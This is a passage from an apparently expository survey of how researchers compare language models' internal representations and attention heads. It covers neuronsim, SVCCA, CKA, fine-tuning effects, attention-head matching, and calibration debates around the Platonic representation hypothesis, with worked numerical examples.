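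Suppose each block adds a change to unit 5 that is unrelated to the unit's earlier values and has a quarter of its original variance. The unit's correlation with its original values would be 1/√1.25, or 0.89, after one block, 0.71 after four, and 0.5 after twelve. By comparison, a random rotation of 768 uncorrelated units would score about 0.12. Units in the later layers would therefore match well simply because each block passes its input along.

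This explanation is an inference, since nobody has tested it on the ten models of the 2020 study, but several results fit it:

- *Deja Vu* (2023) reports that in OPT, a family of GPT-like models, the vector entering an attention or feed-forward step is almost parallel to the vector leaving it. The incoming vector is much longer than what the step adds, except in the first layer. A few large coordinates can dominate such a comparison, though, so it does not guarantee that every unit survives.
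- *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) found that the vectors of adjacent layers in transformers point in similar directions, and concluded that these models do not rotate their axes from layer to layer. It attributes this to skip connections.
- Kornblith and colleagues compared layers within an image network that has skip connections. The vectors recorded after each addition resembled one another, but those recorded inside the blocks did not.

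The recurrent model that Saphra and Lopez studied is a useful contrast because it had no skip connection between its two layers. Each layer was less similar to the model's other layer than to the corresponding layer of the copy with different starting weights. This shows that two layers of one model need not be especially alike, but it isn't direct evidence about units, because SVCCA similarity doesn't depend on which unit is which.

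Skip connections could also help explain the low scores between models. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) suggests that they may tie a network's axes to its input embedding, the table of starting vectors for its vocabulary. Each model in the 2020 study has its own embedding, so its layers could all inherit one set of axes while another model's layers inherit a different set. Neuronsim would then be high within models and low between them, even if the axes had no special meaning in either model. The low scores between models are therefore more informative than the high scores within each model.

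### Family, objective and training text

Models of the same family are more similar to each other than to other models, both in their units and in their whole layers. Under CKA, for example, BERT-base is similar to BERT-large, and the original ELMo is similar to the four-layer version, even though the models in each pair differ in depth.

The best clue to why comes from Transformer-ELMo. Its layers are similar to those of the recurrent ELMo models, but also to GPT's, and they resemble GPT's more than BERT's or XLNet's. Wu and colleagues conclude that the training objective considerably affects similarity. The resemblance to the recurrent ELMo models is weak evidence for this, because those models share Transformer-ELMo's training text as well as its objective. The resemblance to GPT is better evidence, because GPT, BERT and XLNet are all transformers and none was trained on ELMo's text alone,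 but only GPT predicts each word purely from the words before it, as one half of Transformer-ELMo does.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that differences in training text may be a confounder, but retraining all ten models on the same text would have been very expensive.

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) had already run a smaller controlled experiment. They trained transformers with the same text, architecture and starting weights on three tasks: predicting the next word, recovering masked words and translating English into German. They compared the models layer by layer with PWCCA, using all the word pieces in 5,000 sentences. Changing the task made much more difference than changing the starting weights. The translation and masked-word models were closer to each other than to the next-word model. Voita and colleagues suggest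 this may be because both can use words on either side of a position and both have to focus on the word at that position, whereas the next-word model has to predict the following one.

The objective therefore matters even when the text is the same, but it is less clear how much changing only the text matters. Wu and colleagues cite Morcos and colleagues (2018), who found similar CCA scores for recurrent language models trained on different datasets in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. Kornblith and colleagues found that image networks trained on two different picture collections had similar early layers but not similar later ones. If language models behave the same way, differences in training text could account for part of the disagreement between families, especially in the later layers.

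Some of the similarity within a family is present before training. Wu and colleagues used CKA to compare GPT-2 and XLNet models with untrained versions, which had random weights. Untrained models of the same family were still more alike than those of different families, and the layers within each untrained model were very similar to one another. The researchers attribute this to intrinsic aspects of the models in a family. One possible cause, which they do not discuss, is how each family splits words into pieces. Two untrained GPT-2 models receive the same pieces for a given word, whereas an XLNet model may receive different ones, and this alone could make the GPT-2 models' tables more alike.

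Trained and untrained models were mostly dissimilar, except that the bottom layers of trained models resembled many layers of untrained ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that an untrained model may pass its input upwards without meaningfully processing it, so that all its layers stay close to the input. They also note that lower layers settle early in training and may therefore remain closer to their random starting point.

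### Layers at the same depth

Across architectures, lower layers are more similar than higher ones. The simplest explanation is that lower layers are closer to the input words, which are the same for every model. Part of the similarity between lower layers may therefore reflect only that each model can tell words apart. The similarity between trained bottom layers and untrained models supports this explanation.

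Raghu and colleagues had seen the same pattern between two kinds of image network, whose layers became less alike towards the top. Voita and colleagues help to explain why this happens in language models, where the top layers serve different purposes even though the models start from the same input. They estimated how much information each layer's vectors contain about the identity of the current word. In the next-word model, this information declined steadily from bottom to top as information about the coming word built up. In the masked-word model, it also declined at first, but recovered in the top two layers, where the model has to predict the word at that position.

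Wu and colleagues also found that layers in the 12-layer BERT-base corresponded best to layers at about the same relative depth in the 24-layer BERT-large. For example, a layer halfway up BERT-base best matched one about halfway up BERT-large. Kornblith and colleagues had found something similar in image networks, where making a network deeper in effect inserted new layers between the old ones.

This correspondence does not hold between XLNet and BERT, where XLNet's lower layers are more similar to BERT's higher layers. Wu and colleagues speculate that XLNet's random prediction order causes this. In support, they cite their parallel work on word-level and sentence-level tasks, where BERT needed features from its higher layers for the best results but XLNet's lower and middle layers were enough.

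*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found the relative-depth pattern in 24 much larger, openly available models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It compared layers by which texts were nearest neighbours in each, rather than by CKA. The neighbours tended to differ between layers at different depths of one model, but to be similar at corresponding depths of different models. Because the neighbours changed with depth, obvious similarities between texts could not fully explain the agreement between models.

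Adjacent layers of the same model are also very similar, as one would expect if each block makes only a small change. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020) found this in BERT and XLNet using CKA, except that the last two layers, 11 and 12, were much less similar to each other than other adjacent layers were.

### A score for localisation

Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether some layers store information in single units more than others do. They took neuronsim as their measure of localised information and SVCCA as their measure of distributed information. They compared each layer with all other layers and subtracted one average from the other:

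localisation(*X*) = average neuronsim with other layers − average SVCCA with other layers

The score mostly increased with depth in every model, but in BERT and XLNet it fell at first, and in XLNet it fell again near the top. The ELMo models had lower scores than the rest.

The rise surprised Wu and colleagues, because earlier work had found that lower layers capture phenomena that depend on only a few nearby words, and such phenomena presumably take fewer neurons to represent. They noticed that the score seemed to follow the same pattern as a 2019 result by Kawin Ethayarajh, who found that upper layers give the same word more varied vectors in different contexts. They left a direct comparison for future work.

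The score is a flawed measure of localisation because it is a difference, so it can rise when SVCCA falls. Suppose a model's average neuronsim is 0.30 at every layer, while its average SVCCA drops from 0.50 at the bottom to 0.40 at the top. The localisation score then rises from −0.20 to −0.10, although the units match no better. This could be happening here, since whole-layer similarity between models does decline towards the top. Wu and colleagues do not plot the two averages separately by layer, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the rise.

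A layer's score also depends on which other models are in the comparison. A layer of BERT-large is compared with 23 other layers of the same model and 12 of BERT-base, whereas a layer of the original ELMo is compared with only a few layers from the same or closely related models. Since neuronsim is high mainly within models, ELMo's average is bound to be lower. Wu and colleagues warn that the ELMo models may have low scores because they are shallow.

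### What fine-tuning changes

*Fine-tuning* is further training that adapts a model to a particular task. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and XLNet on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests:

- MNLI: decide whether one sentence follows from another.
- QNLI: decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.
- QQP: decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.
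- SST-2: decide whether a sentence expresses a positive or a negative sentiment.

By the CKA measure, fine-tuning changed the top layers much more than the bottom layers, which stayed close to the originals. A reviewer of the paper said this seemed a natural result of training, since the error signal starts at the output and passes down through the network, and Wu and colleagues agreed. Attention patterns also changed most in the top layers.

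In BERT, fine-tuning changed the top layers most for SST-2, perhaps because it is the only one of the four tasks that uses single sentences instead of pairs. In XLNet, fine-tuning on any task made the top layers very different from all layers of the models fine-tuned on other tasks. Wu and colleagues infer that training on several tasks at once may work less well for XLNet than for BERT, but they did not test this.

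Fine-tuning also lowered the localisation score in the top layers. Wu and colleagues suggest that these layers learn high-level tasks that need several neurons to capture. The score may also have fallen because units in the fine-tuned copies of a model no longer matched as closely. The copies start from the same weights, so unit 5 is initially the same unit in each of them. Training on different tasks then changes the top layers in different ways, which can weaken this match and lower neuronsim between the copies even if each copy still stores information in single units.

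Because the lower layers changed so little, Wu and colleagues tried leaving them out of fine-tuning altogether. They froze the bottom or top four or six layers, which means that they kept those layers' weights fixed, and trained the rest for three passes through the data. Raghu and colleagues had earlier frozen the lower layers of image networks partway through training, whereas here the chosen layers stayed frozen throughout. The results with six frozen layers were:

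| Model | Frozen layers | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 92.43 | 84.05 | 91.40 | 91.00 |
| BERT | Bottom six | 93.00 | 84.00 | 91.80 | 90.71 |
| BERT | Top six | 91.97 | 82.53 | 90.13 | 90.61 |
| XLNet | None | 93.92 | 85.97 | 90.35 | 90.55 |
| XLNet | Bottom six | 93.92 | 85.64 | 90.99 | 89.02 |
| XLNet | Top six | 93.12 | 84.84 | 87.88 | 90.75 |

On SST-2 and QNLI, both models did at least as well with the bottom six layers frozen as with none frozen. The gains are too small to show that freezing improves a model. The SST-2 development set has 872 sentences, so BERT's rise from 92.43 to 93.00 is five more correct answers, and the paper gives one result per setting, with no measure of variation between runs. The finding that freezing these layers lowered scores little, if at all, in most cases is more reliable. Wu and colleagues estimate that it saves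 more than half of the computation needed to pass the error signal back through the network.

Freezing the top six layers usually hurt performance more than freezing the bottom six. On QNLI, for example, XLNet lost about 2.5 points with its top six layers frozen and none with its bottom six frozen. The exception was QQP, where XLNet lost about 1.5 points with its bottom layers frozen and none with its top layers frozen. Freezing the layers that change least during fine-tuning therefore does not always hurt performance least.

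## Comparing attention across models

Besides layer representations, researchers can compare transformers' attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others. Wu and colleagues also compared these weights in six of their models (two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet).

Each block has several attention *heads* that run in parallel, twelve per block in BERT-base. For a sentence of ten words, a head produces a table with ten rows and ten columns. Each row lists how much weight the head gives to every word when it updates one of them. The weights are never negative, and each row adds up to 1. In a left-to-right model such as GPT-2, the weights on later words are all 0.

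The rows and columns of an attention table stand for words, so unlike units, they correspond across models. Where a model splits a word into pieces, Wu and colleagues add up the weights going to the pieces and average the weights coming from them. A researcher can therefore compare two heads entry by entry, and only has to work out which heads to compare.

### Measuring how alike two heads are

One kind of measure works like neuronsim. For each head in layer *X*, it finds the most similar head in layer *Y*, then averages over the *H* heads of *X*:

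attnsim(*X*, *Y*) = (1/*H*) Σₖ maxⱼ Sim(head *k* of *X*, head *j* of *Y*)

Wu and colleagues tried three versions of Sim:

- **Matrix norm:** subtract one table from the other and take the size of the difference, averaged over sentences.
- **Pearson correlation:** correlate the two heads' rows for each word, then average over words.
- **Jensen–Shannon divergence:** measure how far each of the two rows is from their average, then average over words.

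Suppose two attention heads from different left-to-right models process "Dogs chase cats". Head A attends to the previous word wherever there is one, while head B tends to attend to the first word.

| Word being updated | Head A's weights on "Dogs", "chase", "cats" | Head B's weights | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dogs" | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| "chase" | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.31 |
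| "cats" | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

For "chase", the average of the two rows is (0.75, 0.25, 0). The divergence of a row *p* from an average *m* is Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*), which is log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 for head A and 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.208 for head B. The average of these two divergences is 0.31. With base-2 logarithms, this measure ranges from 0 for identical rows to 1 for rows with no overlap. Its average over the three words is 0.44. The row correlations are 1, 0.5 and −0.5, which average 0.33, and the size of the difference between the tables is 1.58.

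The norm and the divergence are distances, so smaller values mean more similar heads. The paper doesn't explain how it converts them into similarities.

The other kind of measure takes all the heads of a layer together. For each layer, Wu and colleagues built a table with one row for every pair of words in the same sentence and one column for every head, so a ten-word sentence fills 100 rows. They applied SVCCA, PWCCA and CKA to these tables, as they had to layer representations.

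### Similar heads, different sets of heads

Layers of the same model or family again resembled one another most. Between families, matching single heads by Jensen–Shannon divergence gave fairly high similarities, while CKA on the full sets of heads gave lower ones, the reverse of the result for units. Wu and colleagues conclude that different models have pairs of heads that behave alike, although their full sets of heads differ.

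These two findings are compatible because a best-match score does not account for how many heads of each type a layer has. Suppose layer *X* has eleven copies of one head and one copy of another, and layer *Y* has one copy of the first and eleven of the second. Every head then has a perfect match in the other layer, but if the two types are uncorrelated and vary equally, CKA is only (11 + 11)/(121 + 1), or about 0.18.

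However, the evidence for the contrast is weaker than it looks, because it comes from comparing the brightness of two heatmaps whose scores are on different scales. The study also has no baseline for how well unrelated heads would match. Some agreement is automatic. In the example above, both heads have the same first row because the first word in a left-to-right model can attend only to itself.

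Heads can also match because they share an uninformative attention pattern. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) cites several reports of models giving excessive attention to particular tokens, especially the first. This might help explain why all of GPT-2's layers except the bottom ones looked very similar, but the 2020 study did not test this explanation.

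Some of the resemblances between families were more specific:

- GPT-2's layers, at every depth, resembled the bottom layers of BERT-large. They did not especially resemble XLNet's.
- XLNet's lower layers resembled the higher layers of BERT-base and the middle layers of BERT-large. The layer representations had shown a similar shift, and Wu and colleagues again suspect XLNet's random prediction order.
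- Under SVCCA, layers at the same relative depth in the two GPT-2 models had similar attention, and the same was true to a lesser extent of the XLNet and BERT models.

Overall, Wu and colleagues found the attention results harder to interpret than those for layer representations, with fewer clear patterns in the detail.

### Why heads can match when units do not

The architecture suggests an explanation, though Wu and colleagues do not give it. Leaving aside a scaling factor, an attention layer with input *x* computes

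output = Σᵢ softmax(*xQ*ᵢ*K*ᵢᵀ*x*ᵀ) · *xV*ᵢ*O*ᵢᵀ

where *i* runs over the heads. The matrices *Q*ᵢ and *K*ᵢ produce a score for every pair of words, and the softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1. The result is the head's attention table. *V*ᵢ and *O*ᵢ determine what information the head then passes on.

If we rotate the residual stream and build the reverse rotation into *Q*ᵢ and *K*ᵢ, all the units change but the scores stay the same, and so does every attention table. Neuronsim between the original and rotated models could therefore be very low even though every head has a perfect match.

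A rotation also cannot mix the heads without changing the layer's output, because the softmax acts on each head's scores separately. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) checked this numerically on a layer with two heads of four coordinates each. Of the 40,320 ways to reorder the eight coordinates, only the 1,152 that kept each head's coordinates together left the output unchanged. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) give the general theorem in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*: under mild conditions, two attention layers that compute the same function have the same heads, apart from their order and changes of coordinates inside each head.

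One of those conditions is that no two heads in a layer compute the same scores. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that without this condition, two heads with identical attention tables can replace one, each contributing part of the original output. Two layers can then compute the same function with different numbers of copies of a head, which is how they can have a perfect best-match score but a low CKA.

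This reasoning from the architecture explains how heads could still match when the units are scrambled, but it doesn't show that separately trained models learn the same heads.

### Heads that recur

The best-known evidence that different models develop similar attention heads concerns *induction heads*, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. If a text contains "the cat" and later reaches "the" again, an induction head attends to "cat", which helps the model predict that word. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) summarises later findings that these heads appear in models of many sizes, at similar points in training and at similar relative depths. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) also finds them in two models trained on protein sequences instead of text.

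Trott argues that "the same head" can mean, among other things, a head that does the same job, forms at the same time or sits in the same place. To separate these meanings, Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia, a suite of openly available models trained on the same text. The study covered four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds each. Strong previous-token attention emerged after about 1,000 training steps in all of them, and a single curve over training time explained 95% of the variation in its strength. The layer where these heads formed was much less consistent.

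*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) also found that heads with a more specialised job develop at a similar time across seeds but in different layers. These heads attend from an ambiguous word to the word that clarifies its meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated" in "marinated lamb" or to "friendly" in "friendly lamb". In all nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model, attention to the clarifying word rose most sharply between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

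Those studies looked for heads of a known type. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tried to match every head. They trained 26 kinds of small GPT-like model, with 50 random seeds for most kinds and five for the largest. They matched each head in one copy to the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention tables, measured by cosine similarity over 100 prompts. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity between matched heads was about 1.0 in layer 1 and 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and the drop in stability was larger in deeper models. Training with AdamW, a version of Adam that keeps weights from growing too large, made the heads of the deeper models more stable with almost no change in how well the models predicted text.

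These scores also need a baseline. Heads A and B in the example above have a cosine similarity of 0.55, although they attend mostly to different words. A score of 0.70 may therefore be weaker evidence of a match than it seems, particularly as it is the best of several candidates. Bali and colleagues also found that heads within early and late layers resemble one another, so a head there has several potential matches. Heads in the middle layers are more distinctive, so a close match there is less likely to occur by chance.

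Across model families, an attention head's position is almost no guide to what it does. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. They measured how much each head attended to the prompt rather than to the answer so far, at one word that both models had made up. The correlation between heads in the same position was 0.04. Over 104 such words, it averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

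Bar-Shalom and colleagues then tried to match the heads. They paired layers by relative depth and, within each pair of layers, gave each head one partner with a similar average on this measure. They trained a detector of made-up content on five models and tested it on a sixth, scoring it on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Matching raised the score from 51.5 to 57.1, still below the 59.8 of a detector that used only the model's word probabilities. This is a weak test of whether heads correspond, because the matching relied on one number per head, averaged over a single response.

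A detector whose output doesn't depend on the order of the heads did better, scoring 69.4, or 65.6 without access to word probabilities. Attention patterns therefore carry a signal that transfers to an unfamiliar model, though this result doesn't show which heads in one model correspond to which heads in another.

Some evidence suggests that much larger models also share types of attention head. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) identified two kinds in Llama-3.1-70B as it completed sequences of words arranged in patterns such as AAABAAAB, where each letter stands for a word. One kind attended more to novelty and the other to repetition. Both profiles recurred across 17 models, including versions of Qwen and Phi-4.

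### What attention weights leave out

Even a perfect match between two models' attention tables might reveal little about what information the models use. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that very different attention weights can lead a text classifier to the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation. Wu and colleagues mention the concern but leave others to study how it affects their similarity scores.

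Attention weights alone can be misleading because a head multiplies each weight by a vector that it computes from the attended word. If a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a word whose vector has length 0.1, that word contributes a vector of length 0.09 to the output. A word with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2, more than twice as much. Two heads with identical attention tables can also pass on different information, because their *V* and *O* matrices may differ.

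The finding that two heads distribute their attention alike survives this objection, but showing that they do the same job requires other tests. Rivière and Trott ran two in the main version of the smallest Pythia model. In the first, they changed phrases like "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb". The head that had given the most attention to the clarifying word now attended mainly to "of", so it was largely a previous-token head. Another head in the same layer still attended to "friendly".

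They then disabled these two heads, separately and together, by setting to zero the matrices that produce their attention scores. This hurt the model's ability to distinguish word senses more than disabling two other heads in the same layer did. In the 410-million-parameter model, disabling the heads that had seemed most specialised for the task had a far smaller effect, perhaps because that model has 16 times as many heads and some of them overlap in function.

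Bali and colleagues also disabled heads and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In later layers, the heads that matched poorly across seeds tended to matter more than those that matched well, although the correlations were small and noisy. The average similarity over all heads can therefore be high even if the heads a model depends on most have no close counterpart. Rivière and Trott did not repeat their disabling test on the nine seeds, so it is unknown whether the heads that recur across those seeds also serve the same function.

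## Whole-layer comparisons of later models, and how much agreement is chance

Since 2020, researchers have compared many larger models, and some have concluded that models become more alike as they improve. That conclusion depends on how similar two unrelated layers would look by chance. This chance similarity varies with the similarity score used, the width of the layers and the number of inputs.

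### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and with different objectives converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph of a red ball and the words "a red ball" are like two shadows of the same object. If the hypothesis is right, a model trained on photographs and a model trained on text should come to represent the world in similar ways.

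Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models by checking which photographs in a set each model represented as nearest neighbours. Models that did well on many visual tasks resembled one another more than weak models did. They then ran images from Wikipedia through vision models and the images' captions through language models, and counted shared neighbours. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models.

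The highest score was 0.16 out of a possible 1, so an image and its caption shared 1.6 of their ten neighbours on average. With roughly a thousand captioned images, chance would give only about 0.01, so the agreement is real, but most neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether the score reflects strong alignment with noise or weak alignment.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why models might converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for a model that has to do many tasks, a larger model is more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

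They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every observation corresponds to exactly one event. A model that learns to tell which observations occur close together in time will, under mild conditions, arrange its vectors so that

⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ = log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) ] + constant

The left side is the product of the vectors for observations *a* and *b*. The right side measures how much more often they occur together than they would if they were unrelated. Photographs and sentences come from the same events, so these frequencies are the same for both, and both models learn the same products. Rotating a model's vectors leaves all the products unchanged, so even in this ideal case the argument gives reason to expect matching layers but not matching units.

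Real observations don't satisfy the assumption. Huh and colleagues note, for example, that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Vision and language models agreed more when the captions were more detailed, which is consistent with this limit.

### Why larger models score higher by chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons why bigger models can look more alike even if their layers are unrelated. Bigger models have wider layers and more of them.

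Width matters because of the squared covariances that CKA adds up. In a finite sample, two unrelated units almost never have a covariance of exactly zero, and squaring makes every small accident positive. For *n* inputs and two layers of *d* independent units with variance 1, Gröger and colleagues show that the accidents add up to *d*²/(*n* − 1) on average. The terms that CKA divides by come to about *d* + *d*²/*n*, so

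chance CKA ≈ (*d*²/*n*) / (*d* + *d*²/*n*) = *d*/(*n* + *d*)

Two unrelated layers would have a CKA score of about 0.84 with 4,096 units and 800 inputs, but 0.02 with 768 units and 40,000 words. The 2020 study of ELMo, BERT, GPT and XLNet was close to the second case, so width did little to inflate its scores.

The formula is only a guide, because it assumes that variance is spread evenly over all directions. In real layers, a few directions usually have much more variance than the rest. A better value for *d* is then the *effective dimension*, (Σ*λ*)²/Σ*λ*², where the *λ*s are the variances along a layer's uncorrelated directions. Ten directions with equal variance have an effective dimension of 10, but if one of them has nearly all the variance, the effective dimension is close to 1.

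| Effective dimension | Chance CKA, 200 inputs | 800 inputs | 40,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| 768 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.09 |

Width also inflates CKA when two layers have something in common. Suppose half of each layer's variance comes from a shared signal and the rest is independent noise. With unlimited data, CKA would be 0.25, but Gröger and colleagues prove that with a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider.

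The chance level of mutual *k*-nearest neighbours, by contrast, is *k*/(*n* − 1) at any width. RSA's chance level stayed near zero in simulations with unrelated data.

The second source of inflation is the search for the best match. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Suppose chance scores average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the comparisons were independent, the best of the 144 pairs from two 12-layer models would average about 0.153, and the best of the 1,024 pairs from two 32-layer models about 0.165. Neighbouring layers resemble one another, so the real inflation is smaller, but it is still greater for deeper models.

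### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring the chance level directly:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and take the maximum, *s*.
2. Shuffle the rows of one model's tables, using the same shuffle for all its layers. An image of a bridge might now be paired with a caption about a dog.
3. Recompute every score and take the maximum again.
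4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times with new shuffles.
5. Sort all the maxima, including the real one, and find the value *τ* at the 95% point. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
6. Report (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or 0 if *s* is below *τ*.

With a threshold of 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.20, while a perfect score remains 1. Shuffling breaks only the link between the two models' inputs and doesn't change each layer's width or spread of variance. Because the maximum is taken in every round, the threshold also reflects the search over layers.

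They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The table gives the correlation between each score and the language model's capability.

| Score | Correlation with capability, before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (*k* = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

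Calibration left much weaker evidence that global similarity grows with capability, though a correlation of 0.45 remained for linear CKA. The trend in shared neighbours barely changed. All 204 pairs still agreed more than chance would explain on both kinds of score.

Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that depends almost entirely on the exact distances between very close inputs. After calibration, most model pairs agreed no more than expected by chance. They conclude that better models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how close those neighbours are. They call this the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, because models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

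### Has global convergence really disappeared?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the calibration can remove a real trend. Chance CKA grows with effective dimension, which can vary from layer to layer, so the layers with the highest real score may not be the ones with the highest chance score. Calibrating the maximum score across layers can therefore compare one layer's score with another layer's chance level.

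For example, suppose the best layer pair of a small model scores 0.40 and the highest chance level of any pair is 0.10. The calibrated score is 0.30/0.90, or 0.33. In a larger model, the best pair scores 0.50 with a chance level of 0.10, but a different pair has a chance level of 0.30. The calibrated score is 0.20/0.70, or 0.29, so a real increase looks like a decrease. If the best pair were calibrated against its own chance level, the score would rise to 0.44.

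Something like this seems to happen in practice. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of single models. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the trend in calibrated CKA had the same direction, halfway up the language model and at its last layer.

The result for unbiased CKA also fits their argument. That version already removes the inflation from width, yet its correlation with capability still fell from 0.65 to −0.01, which suggests that the treatment of the maximum matters a good deal. Global convergence between vision and language models is therefore unproven, but the shuffling test has not ruled it out.

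*Back into Plato's Cave*, another 2026 study, found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of inputs if *k* stays the same. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to scale. Ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs are the closest 1%, but among 100,000 inputs they are the closest 0.01%, so overlap in the larger test depends on much finer distinctions. When they increased *k* in proportion to the number of inputs, overlap stayed nearly stable in several of their tests.

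Another 2026 study, *Structure over Geometry*, found signs of global convergence in *minimum spanning trees*, which connect all the inputs with the shortest possible total length of links. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this evidence is also mostly local.

Model outputs offer another way to study convergence, without any of these scores. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that copies of a model give to the next word piece. They used five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five random seeds each. Agreement went through four phases:

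- Until about step 16 of training, it barely changed, because all the models gave nearly equal probability to everything.
- From step 16 to 256, it rose sharply as the models learned how common each word piece is.
- From step 256 to 2,000, it fell sharply as they began to use context, each in its own way.
- After step 2,000, it slowly rose again in the larger models. The smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun.

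This supports the idea that size helps models converge, but only within a narrow range of small models. However, the models steadily improved at predicting text even while they were growing apart, so better prediction does not by itself make models more alike. By the end of training, copies agreed well on frequent words and function words such as "the", but they agreed less on rare words than they had before training.

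### When one direction dominates

Calibration removes chance agreement, but a few high-variance directions can still dominate CKA, and in a layer of realistic width a single direction can be enough to do so.

Suppose two layers each have 768 uncorrelated directions. One has a variance of 100 and is the same in both layers. The other 767 have a variance of 1 and are unrelated between the layers. The shared direction contributes 100² to the top of the CKA formula, and the bottom is 100² + 767, so

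CKA = 10,000/10,767 = 0.93

The layers agree in one direction out of 768. The effective dimension here is only about 70, so the chance level with 800 inputs is about 0.08. Calibration would leave the score close to 0.93.

If the dominant direction separates questions about mathematics from questions about science, the models share a real but coarse distinction. But the direction could instead reflect prompt length, and then we learn little about language from the agreement. A researcher can remove the direction from both layers and recompute the score to see what else they share. In this example, the score would fall to the chance level.

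### Close sentences and distant ones

The vision studies compare models of different kinds, whereas Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models with each other: eight that read in both directions (such as BERT), two versions of GPT-2, and six newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 7 billion parameters. They averaged the second-to-last layer's vectors for all the words in each sentence, then compared the distances between sentences across models.

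Their version of RSA for comparing close and distant pairs, *neighbourhood-weighted RSA*, gives each pair of sentences a weight *w*:

NW-RSA = Σ *w u v* / √( Σ *w u*² · Σ *w v*² )

Here *u* and *v* are a pair's distance ranks in the two models, each minus its weighted average. In the simplest version, *w* is 1 if either sentence is among the other's *k* nearest neighbours in at least one model, and 0 otherwise. When *k* is large enough to include every other sentence, the score is ordinary RSA.

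With 10,000 sentences from the web, NW-RSA was near 0.10 when each sentence's neighbourhood was the closest 0.5% of the set. It rose to about 0.31 when the neighbourhood was the closest 20%, compared with roughly 0.53 for all pairs.

The local agreement score of 0.10 is still well above chance. If two layers were unrelated, half of the selected pairs would be close in the first model and at a random distance in the second, and the other half would be the reverse. Pairs that were close in one model would then tend to be distant in the other, giving a correlation of −0.6 in the limit of very small neighbourhoods.

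A second version avoids this problem by using weights that shrink gradually as a pair's distance grows in either model. Its chance level is about zero at every scale, and agreement was again weak locally and stronger globally. Some of the remaining gap between local and global agreement may be statistical, because close pairs cover a narrow range of distances, and the same amount of noise lowers a correlation more when the range is narrow.

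This is compatible with Gröger and colleagues' finding that convergence is local. Wu and Khosla compare two scales within the same pair of models, whereas Gröger and colleagues, in their vision and language study, measure how each score changes as models improve. Suppose a pair of weak models scores 0.50 globally and 0.10 locally, and a pair of strong models scores 0.50 and 0.20. Global agreement is higher than local agreement in both pairs, but only local agreement increases from the weak pair to the strong pair.

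### What the agreement is about

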